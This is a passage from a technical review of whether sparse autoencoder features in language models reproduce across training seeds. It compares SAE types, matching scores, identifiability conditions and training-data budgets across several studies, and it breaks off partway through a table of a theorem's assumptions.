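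Early layers seem to be the least reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia and less in the early layers and the last layer. In Gerasimov and colleagues' narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Using MLP outputs instead of the residual stream has no consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose saw more overlap for MLP outputs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

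### Does the type of SAE matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer at the same width. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
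| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

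ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct less well than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The results in the table suggest that this trade-off explains only part of the difference in stability. The second ReLU SAE has nearly the same explained variance as the first TopK SAE and far fewer unstable features, although it uses almost three times as many active features. JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable features. So TopK seems to be less stable than some alternatives even at equal reconstruction quality.

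Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the lowest agreement of seven types on Pythia 160M, at 0.47, and again the lowest on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.57.

Dead features are the most likely explanation. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had many dead or very rare features, which pull the average down. If the live features matched as well as those of the TopK SAE (0.82) and the dead ones matched only at chance (around 0.14), about half of the dictionary would have to be dead to give an average of 0.47. This is plausible, since 44% of the features in Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 SAE were dead. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs can't have had many dead features that stayed near their random starting directions, because such features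 would count as unstable, and only 0.3% of features were unstable.

The L1 penalty probably doesn't explain the difference. Song and colleagues' Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, also use an L1 penalty, but they had few dead features and scored 0.74 on Pythia. Scoring only the live features of each SAE type would show whether dead features account for the whole difference.

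### Can the TopK results be reconciled?

The main TopK experiments differ in almost every setting:

| Activations | Width | $k$ | Tokens | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, output of sixth MLP | 32,768 | not reported | 8 billion | Strict match | 42% |
| GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 64 | 1 billion | Decoder only, nearest neighbour at 0.7 or above | about 75% |
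| Pythia 160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 20 | 500 million | Decoder only, mean cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.82 |

Song and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.82 but not the share of pairs above 0.7. We can bound that share using their counts of pairs in each range of cosines. About 83% of pairs (13,640 of 16,383) have a cosine of 0.58 or above, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. For the overall average to reach 0.82, the pairs in this group must average at least 0.89, which requires at least 64% of them to be above 0.7. The share for the whole dictionary is therefore between about 54% and 83%. It is probably well above 54%, because a share that low would require every pair in the group to have a cosine of either 1 or just under 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% falls within this range, so the two results are compatible.

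Paulo and Belrose's result is lower on either scale. Their pairs have an average cosine of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agree and 0.33 where they differ, so the overall average cannot exceed 0.72. The 0.72 combines encoder and decoder cosines, so the decoder-only average could be somewhat higher. Even so, the difference between reporting an average and reporting a share probably explains only part of the gap.

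Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, matching the model, width and cosine threshold in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. At layer 7, 57% of the features were stable, so any two runs must share more than half of their features on average, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose.

The token budget can't explain the remaining gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens and found that longer training increases overlap. Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give similar results at equal width. The gap could still come from the encoder requirement, $k$, the choice of activations or the training text.

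The encoder requirement can greatly lower the share of features that match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* scored the same runs with and without it. For SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a decoder neighbour above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% were strict matches. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the figures were under 10% and under 2%. The effect must be smaller in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where 42% of features pass the strict test. Paulo and Belrose do not report a decoder-only share, but they have released their trained SAEs, so anyone could calculate it without training new ones and find out how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule.

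The effect of $k$ is harder to determine without knowing its value in Paulo and Belrose's main run. If it was well above 64, we would expect a lower overlap based on the trend in the other studies. We also cannot separate the effect of the MLP output from that of the training text using the published results, because both changed together.

Some differences come from training details that are not in the table. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* both trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and compared decoder directions at a threshold of 0.7. One found that fewer than 10% of features had a match, and the other that 64% had a match in both of two other runs at $k = 64$. The dictionaries with low agreement were twice as wide, but doubling the width elsewhere mostly had a far smaller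 effect.

Undertraining could explain such a gap. In the runs with low agreement, the mean cosine to the nearest neighbour was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.18 for random directions. Each feature's encoder and decoder directions also started out identical, so a feature that barely moved during training would pass that paper's test for being alive (an encoder-decoder cosine above 0.1) and still match nothing in another run. Good reconstruction would not rule out undertraining. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of its chance level.

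The low figure for Llama 3 8B, 30%, is the hardest to interpret. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs diverge with increasing scale, but their Llama and Pythia SAEs differ in model, width and training text. Gerasimov and colleagues found a higher share of stable features in the largest of three models. With 16,384 features, 56% to 68% were stable in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer, compared with 42% to 51% in Pythia 160M and 34% to 48% in GPT-2. That width is small relative to Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which may have helped. But 48% to 59% were stable with 65,536 features, when the number of features per dimension was close to that of the Llama SAEs. A larger model does not necessarily give less reproducible features, and the Llama figure may be due as much to the strict match and the training settings as to model size.

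## Why do some features not come back?

A feature might be missing from the next run for at least four reasons. Training may have stopped at a different local optimum, a solution that small changes to the weights can't improve but that isn't the best available. The objective may have several equally good solutions, so even perfect training would not favour one. One run may have split the feature into narrower ones or merged it with others. Or the feature may fit noise rather than structure that another run could recover.

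The distinction matters because better optimisation can fix a local optimum but can't break a tie. Each cause should also leave a different trace:

| Cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Different local optimum | Runs end with different losses, and those with lower losses agree more |
| Several equally good answers | Runs end with the same loss and often span the same subspace |
| Splitting or merging | A few features of one run add up to one feature of the other |
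| Noise | The feature has no counterpart and does not help to reconstruct new data |

These traces can overlap. An objective with thousands of almost equally good local optima, for example, would look much like one with exact ties.

### Three features in a plane

A tie needs only two dimensions. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent some concept, and each SAE has three features to cover it. Run A's features point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B's at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The cosines between them are:

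| | B at 60° | B at 180° | B at 300° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0° | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A at 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A at 240° | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each feature's best match in the other run has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But the features from both runs span the same plane, and either set can produce any vector in that plane by combining two neighbouring features with non-negative activations.

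The usual scores don't show that these two runs found the same plane. Their MMCS is below the $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, expected by chance if run B's features pointed in random directions within the plane. Their PW-MCC is a perfect 1, because PW-MCC ignores signs and every feature in run A has an exact opposite in run B.

Whether one run has a lower loss than the other depends on the data and the objective. If the inputs are spread evenly around the plane, rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder together by 60 degrees doesn't change its loss, so the two runs tie exactly. Now suppose that most inputs point at 0, 120 or 240 degrees. Run A can rebuild an input of length one at 0 degrees with a single activation of 1, while run B needs two activations of 1. An L1 penalty is therefore twice as large for run B, which gives run A the lower loss. TopK has no such penalty, so if two features are available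 for this plane and the encoder is ideal, both runs reach zero error. Run A would then have an advantage only if other concepts competed for the second slot. This difference may partly explain why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had so few unstable features on GPT-2.

However, rotation in a plane cannot explain many missing features. If each run has four evenly spaced features, every feature is within 45 degrees of one in the other run. Their cosine is therefore at least about 0.71, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7. Rotation is a much bigger problem in larger subspaces. A random direction has about a 25% chance of matching a given feature at 0.7 in a plane, but less than a 1% chance in ten dimensions.

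### When is there only one answer?

A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the training objective fix one answer, up to order, sign and scale. Nelson and colleagues define this for SAEs by comparing two independent runs. Let $f$ and $f'$ be their encoders, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with infinite data, some reordering $\Pi$ of the features (with sign flips allowed) satisfies

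$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D$$

for almost every input $x$. The definition puts no upper limit on the tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$, so identifiability is really a matter of degree. It also does not mention any true set of concepts. Two runs could satisfy it perfectly and both be wrong about how the model works, but if they disagree, they cannot both have found the one correct list.

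Nelson and colleagues name three properties of ordinary SAEs that obstruct identifiability:

- **Activations cannot be negative.** An SAE therefore often learns two opposite directions to represent the two ends of one axis. This wastes capacity, and the classical uniqueness theorems exclude dictionaries with such pairs.
- **The dictionary may be badly conditioned.** If features that fire together point in similar directions, quite different codes can give almost the same reconstruction.
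- **The encoder is too simple.** It applies one linear map and then discards most of the results, which may not find the best sparse code even with the right dictionary.

They tested the last point on synthetic data, using SAEs that allow negative activations. Matched features in dictionaries from different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of 0.94, but the sets of features active on the same input had an overlap of only 0.49. When a slower search algorithm chose the codes for the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91.

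The classical theorems come from sparse dictionary learning, an older field that studies how to recover a set of directions from sparse sums of them. Song and colleagues adapt a 2015 result by Hillar and Sommer, which depends on the spark condition. A dictionary $A$ meets this condition at sparsity $k$ if no two codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries produce the same vector:

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

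The condition requires every set of $2k$ features to be linearly independent. Run A in the plane fails it at $k = 2$ because its direction at 0 degrees equals minus the sum of the other two. More generally, a dictionary fails if any subspace with fewer than $2k$ dimensions contains more features than dimensions. At $k = 64$, such a subspace can have up to 127 dimensions. Banning negative activations gives each vector in the plane just one code in run A, but run B remains an equally valid dictionary.

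If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and exactly reproduce the same sufficiently varied set of sparse vectors, the theorem guarantees that they are identical up to order and scale. The theorem uses a set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ vectors, where $F$ is the dictionary width. For Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 16,384 features and $k = 20$, that is more than $10^{133}$ vectors, but they trained on $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. A smaller set might also be enough, so this gap does not prove that the dictionary isn't unique. However, the guarantee can't be applied to real SAEs, and Song and colleagues treat their high scores on real activations as empirical evidence only.

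Nelson and colleagues prove a more practical theorem, which considers only the combinations of features that actually occur. Take any two inputs, and let $S$ be the set of features that fire on at least one of them. The dictionary must approximately preserve the length of any code $z$ that uses those features:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|D_S z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

This is an approximate version of the restricted isometry property from signal processing. With three further conditions, it makes two runs agree more and more closely as their reconstruction error approaches zero. Real activations could break any of the four:

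| Condition | What it requires | How real activations may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Both SAEs closely rebuild almost every input | The main GPT-2 SAEs leave about 11% of the variance unexplained |
| Approximate restricted isometry | Features in $S$ are nearly orthogonal to one another | Features for related concepts may point in similar directions |
| Rich combinations | Some pairs of inputs share only one feature, for every feature | A "Paris" feature may never fire without a "city" feature |
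| Diverse strengths | The strengths of the active features vary independently | Several features may share a concept that varies in only one way |

The last condition replaces one that was too weak, an error Nelson and colleagues found when they checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean after the conference had accepted the paper. They regard violations of the new condition as pathological. That may be optimistic, since the condition fails whenever $k$ features describe data with fewer than $k$ degrees of freedom.

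These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so runs may still agree when one fails. The dictionary Nelson and colleagues use to prove that codes can be ambiguous is also far from realistic. Its features all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and at least four lie in one plane, so two different pairs of them can produce any vector in that plane. A real SAE with $k = 40$ in a 768-dimensional model could not reconstruct activations well if all its features lay in a 40-dimensional subspace.

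### Did training stop in different places?

The main evidence for local optima also comes from Nelson and colleagues. They generated 768-dimensional data from 4,096 random directions, so there was one correct dictionary to find. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained with different seeds had a mean matched cosine of 0.61. A variant designed to remove all three obstacles reached 0.999.

On real activations from Pythia 160M, the same variant reduced the reconstruction error by about 11%, but agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues infer that the encoder is no longer the problem and that optimisation probably is. They also acknowledge that 4,096 features may be too few to represent the activations.

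However, ties would explain this result equally well. The synthetic data was built to have one right answer, but real activations may have several. In that case, even a training method that reliably finds a single right answer could return different answers on different runs. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the runs with lower losses also agree more with one another.

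Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across many runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE, so the unstable features in an ordinary run are not necessary for that level of reconstruction. A dictionary with many unstable features and one with few seem to be nearly tied on the training objective.

### Too many features or too few

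Splitting and merging can make two runs disagree even when they have the same width. Song and colleagues studied this on artificial data with a known number of true features. With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the average cosine to the true features was 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The SAE had room for several versions of each true feature, and different runs learned different versions. With 80 SAE features for 800 true ones, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60, because the SAE had to leave out or combine most of the true features.

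Whether merged features still match depends on how many were merged. If one run combines two orthogonal features into their average, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the 0.7 threshold for a match. If it combines three, the cosine falls to 0.58 and none of them match.

A single dictionary can be too wide for some concepts and too narrow for others. In another experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten groups of 80, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The number of the SAE's 80 features that went to each group grew as the group's frequency to the power of about 1.34, so common groups got more than a proportional share. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 SAE features and the rarest gets fewer than two.

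Rare features may recur less often in language models because the dictionary has room for only a few of them, and the seed influences which ones it learns. A real feature can therefore appear in only one run.

### What the unstable features have in common

If unstable features only fitted noise, deleting them should do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones from a GPT-2 SAE and comparing the damage on held-out text. They deleted four times as many unstable features because these fire less often and tend to be weaker. Based on the average firing rates, deleting the unstable group removes about 1.6 times as many activations as deleting the stable group.

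Deleting unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while deleting far fewer stable ones reduced it much more. The pattern was similar for GPT-2's next-token loss when the reduced reconstruction replaced the original activations. These results are consistent with the unstable features being noise, but also with them representing narrow spelling patterns that matter on only a few tokens, since either could have little effect on an average over all tokens.

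The directions of the unstable features are better evidence that they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions each group occupies using the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions, then

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is $r$ when the directions are spread equally over $r$ dimensions, and lower when a few dimensions dominate. It was roughly 450 to 500 for sets of unstable features (0.59 to 0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable sets of the same size (about 0.80).

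They then checked whether different runs use the same dimensions. They took the $r$ leading directions of the unstable features in run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable features in run $s$ lies within their span:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

Here $P_a(r)$ projects onto the $r$ directions, and $X_s$ holds the decoder directions of run $s$. The subspace from one run was a good approximation for the other runs.

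This result needs a chance baseline, because large subspaces always overlap. A random subspace with $r$ dimensions captures $r/768$ of the squared length on average, which is 65% for 500 dimensions. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 232 dimensions. A high score at large $r$ is therefore weak evidence, and a better test is how far the score exceeds $r/768$ when $r$ is small. Gerasimov and colleagues report a random baseline for their synthetic data but not for GPT-2.

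Even if the unstable features of run $a$ predicted those of run $s$ better than a random subspace did, the shared dimensions might not be specific to unstable features. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and features fitted to noise would probably tend toward the high-variance directions in every run. A stricter test would replace the unstable features of run $a$ with an equal number of its stable ones. If these predicted the unstable features of run $s$ equally well, the unstable features would have no subspace of their own.

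Another of their experiments comes closer to this test. A linear classifier learned to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on other runs as on the run used to train it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature as unstable. Unstable features from different seeds therefore tend to point towards the same part of the space. But this result does not show which directions within that region the model uses, so it is little help to someone looking for a particular feature.

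### A synthetic test of the subspace explanation

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to check that crowding in a small subspace can produce unstable features. Of the 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features at equal strength. TopK SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, even though the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across runs than expected by chance.

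The result shows that the proposed cause is sufficient in a simple case. The equal strengths violate Nelson and colleagues' diversity condition, so 80 features were recoverable even though that condition was not met.

But differences in direction within the plane cannot fully explain the 0.25. If each run had just five random features in the plane, a feature would have a match at 0.7 about 77% of the time. Most of the learned features must therefore point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in some of the general features, which would be closer to merging than to a free choice of axes.

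Some information about the original features survives. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable feature fired, added that feature back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features in the plane than the SAE's own directions were. The method requires knowing the number of true features, and it did not improve reconstruction, so it is only a diagnostic. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

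### Concepts that are not single directions

A model might also represent a concept as a curve or surface, in which case there is no single set of directions to recover. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, where, for example, the days of the week form a cycle and colours form a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Gradually moving the activations from the centre of one day's examples to the centre of the next day's changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

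An SAE can capture a shape of this kind with a small fixed group of features that span the subspace containing it, and any basis for that subspace works. It can also tile the shape, with different features covering different regions. Bhalla and colleagues call the result shattering if the regions barely overlap, and dilution if many redundant features fire together. Two runs could place their tiles at different positions and reconstruct the shape equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that unstable features therefore follow naturally from the geometry.

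The five types of SAE trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. Reconstruction of each shape kept improving as the number of features rose well past the number of dimensions in its subspace. On the "years" curve, most SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, matching the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. In artificial data, small values of $k$ gave shattering, intermediate values gave compact capture, and large values gave dilution. This fits the finding that agreement between seeds falls at large $k$, since redundant features allow more ways to divide the reconstruction among them.

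These experiments varied the type of SAE, its width and its sparsity, but not the seed, so the link to instability is inferred rather than measured. That inference also has the same limit as the plane example. If two runs each spaced seven features evenly around the same flat circle, every feature would have a neighbour in the other run with a cosine of at least 0.90, wherever each run placed them. Tiling can leave features unmatched only if the shape extends into more dimensions or the tiles are few or uneven.

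Testing the argument across seeds would require comparing groups of features, and decoder directions identify those groups poorly. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to group them by concept. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, but measures based on which features fire together worked well.

### Noise and random networks

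Noise can enter through the starting weights or the data, and changing only the seed tests only for noise from the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same text in all their main runs, so a feature produced by an accidental pattern in that text could appear in every run and count as stable.

A network with random weights is a clearer case because it has learned nothing. In the untrained GPT-2 described earlier, stability collapsed, but features could still get high explanation scores.

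Heap et al. studied these scores using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with their original untrained versions, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE and then judged which highlighted tokens fitted each explanation. The scores for trained and random networks were often close, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

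The control suggests that random networks do so well because their weights still turn the same token into a similar vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for that token, and such a feature is easy to explain. Heap et al. found that features from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, but the explanation scores did not reflect this difference. Heap et al. do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

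An SAE may score well without learning much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Such features would differ between seeds because their starting points differ, but they could still look meaningful.

However, low stability in a random network does not prove that its features are noise. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs had only 16,384 features. If each run learned features for a different selection of tokens, few features would recur, even though each described a real regularity in the activations. We could test this by training much wider SAEs on the random network and checking whether the token features start to recur.

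## Does more training data make runs agree?

More data should fix noise more easily than any other possible cause of disagreement between runs. Runs trained on more data do agree more, but experiments that add data usually also train for longer, and some features still fail to recur after 10 billion tokens.

### Tokens, steps and passes

"More data" can mean more distinct tokens, more optimisation steps (updates to the SAE's weights) or more passes over the same tokens. One equation links the three:

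$$\text{steps} \times \text{batch size} = \text{distinct tokens} \times \text{passes}$$

With batches of 2,048 tokens, one pass over 500 million tokens takes about 244,000 steps, and one pass over 5 million takes about 2,400. Giving both SAEs the same number of steps at that batch size would require 100 passes over the smaller dataset.

These quantities should affect agreement in different ways. More distinct tokens provide more examples of rare features. A feature that fires once per million tokens fires about 5 times in the smaller dataset and 500 times in the larger one. More steps give the SAE time to converge, whether or not the tokens are new. Repeated passes add steps without adding examples, so the SAE may begin to fit accidental patterns in its sample.

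### Small runs against a 500-million-token reference

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data an SAE needs. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, with dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 features. Matryoshka BatchTopK also trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations. For each setting, they trained a reference SAE on 500 million activations from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They trained the smaller runs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations, by keeping a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the same kind of stream.

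They then counted strict matches with the reference for two of the four types:

| Model | SAE type | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

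The share rises with the number of training tokens in all six rows, with no sign of levelling off. In each row, the doubling from 25 to 50 million tokens added more matches than the average doubling between 5 and 25 million.

Many unmatched features were close to matching. For BatchTopK on Qwen3 8B at 50 million tokens, 18% of features passed at a threshold of 0.7, but 49% passed at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. At 5 million tokens on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of BatchTopK features were strict matches, but 67% had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder matchings. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that small runs learn recognisable counterparts of the reference features well before they learn the exact directions.

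### Did the runs start from the same weights?

That conclusion depends on whether the small runs and the reference had separate initial weights, which Ghosh and colleagues do not state. Their examples suggest that the runs shared initial weights. In two of the three matched pairs they describe from the ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the feature has the same number in both runs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). If the two runs ordered their 16,384 features independently, the chance of at least two such matches in three pairs would be about one in 90 million.

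Some "counterparts" may therefore only reflect the shared starting weights, and feature 2782 looks like an example. The two matchings agree on the pair, but the mean of its encoder and decoder cosines is below 0.2. Its explanation mentions the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions in the small run, but LaTeX code and mathematical formatting in the reference, so there is little reason to call the pair one feature.

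Dead features could also inflate the strict match rates, because a feature that stays near the same starting direction in both runs counts as a near-perfect match. This might partly explain why ReLU SAEs already match on 19% to 28% of features at 5 million tokens, while BatchTopK SAEs, which had an extra loss term to revive dead features, match on 1% to 2%. Counting only live features would show whether it does.

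The table has a more basic problem as a measure of reproducibility. A run that has the reference's initial weights and text stream and keeps all the activations is the reference again. The share of matches must therefore climb to about 100% at 500 million tokens, however much the result depends on the seed. The rise from 2% to 29% shows small runs approaching one particular SAE, but we cannot infer from it whether two large runs would agree.

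We would need a second 500-million-token run from another seed to judge whether 29% is low, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report one. If two such runs matched on 35% of features, 29% would be most of the agreement we could expect from a smaller run, but it would be less than a third if they matched on 90%.

### How many steps did the small runs take?

It is also unclear whether the extra matches come from more data or from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used the same number of optimisation steps for every budget and used each retained activation once. These statements cannot both be true at their stated batch size of 2,048, because using each activation once would give the 5-million-token run about 2,400 steps and the reference run about 244,000.

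The training setup raises the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps. If it rises steadily, a run of 2,400 steps would end with the penalty at about half strength. Among the 16,384-feature ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the reference SAE has about 84 active features per token at a penalty of 0.06 and about 271 at 0.03. The 5-million-token run with a penalty of 0.06 had about 83, almost the same as its reference. It seems to have reached the full penalty, so either it took at least 5,000 steps or its warm-up was shorter than the paper describes.

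If the small runs repeated their activations to keep the number of training steps equal, the extra matches come from more distinct data. If they took fewer steps, the larger budgets also had up to ten times as much training as the smallest one, and that alone might account for the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to check which happened.

### Good scores arrive before matching features

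The same SAEs did well on standard tests at small budgets. Ghosh and colleagues ran SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. These are some of the results for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features and $k = 80$, where higher is better:

| Test | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
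| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Freedom from feature absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's original activations. A score of 1 means no loss of performance, and 0 means the SAE does no better than setting the activations to zero. Sparse probing checks whether a single feature can detect a given concept. Feature absorption occurs when other features take over part of what a concept's main feature should cover. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. Unlearning tests whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject without removing other knowledge.

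Loss recovered is the only metric that improves fairly steadily, and it comes close to the reference early. But because setting the activations to zero is so damaging, small differences near 1 matter. The 5-million-token SAE fails to recover 2.1% of the loss, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%. The 50-million-token SAE fails to recover about 15% more than the reference.

The other scores rise and fall without a clear pattern, and some of this is probably noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked SAEBench by rerunning its tests on the same SAE with new seeds, using synthetic SAEs with known answers, and seeing whether the tests could distinguish SAEs from different points in training. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, both of which Ghosh and colleagues report, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends against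 using them. The remaining tests were also noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed.

Averaging over settings reduces the noise. Ghosh and colleagues compared each small run with its reference in paired tests. Across the ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the reference had better loss recovered than the small runs at every budget, though by only 0.002 at 50 million tokens. It was worse on feature absorption at every budget, by 0.098 against the 5-million-token runs. These differences were too consistent to be noise, so more data did not improve every property. The BatchTopK comparisons rest on only four settings each, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two budgets are equivalent.

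*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran such tests on SAEs trained with the encoder or decoder frozen at its random starting weights, or with the decoder allowed to move only slightly. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability (compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs), 0.69 on sparse probing (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (compared with 0.72). If an SAE with a partly random dictionary can do this well, a good score at 5 million tokens doesn't show that the SAE has found the features a larger run would find.

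Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the token budget based on what the SAE is for. A small budget may be enough for reconstruction or an average test score, but anyone studying individual features should check that those features recur across runs. This advice still holds despite the problems with the matching experiment, because they would mostly make the small runs look more like the reference than they are.

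### A theorem with no token count

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. Let $\bar D_{1,N}$ be the decoder directions, scaled to length one, of an SAE trained on $N$ activations. Let $\bar D_{q,N}$ be those of an SAE trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. The distance between the two dictionaries is

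$$d_D = \min_P \left\|\bar D_{q,N} - \bar D_{1,N}P\right\|_F$$

where $P$ can be any reordering of the features. The theorem states that for any fixed $q$ above zero, this distance goes to zero in probability as $N$ goes to infinity. The same holds for the encoder directions. It needs four assumptions, and more data helps with only some of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | Does more data help? |
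|---|---|---|
| Common objective | Both runs have the same architecture and loss, and sample the same distribution of activations | No |
| Statistical consistency | The average loss on the sample approaches the average over the whole distribution, for all possible SAEs at once | Yes |
| Optimisation consistency | Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on its sample | Only if it brings more training, and not if training is stuck in a local optimum |
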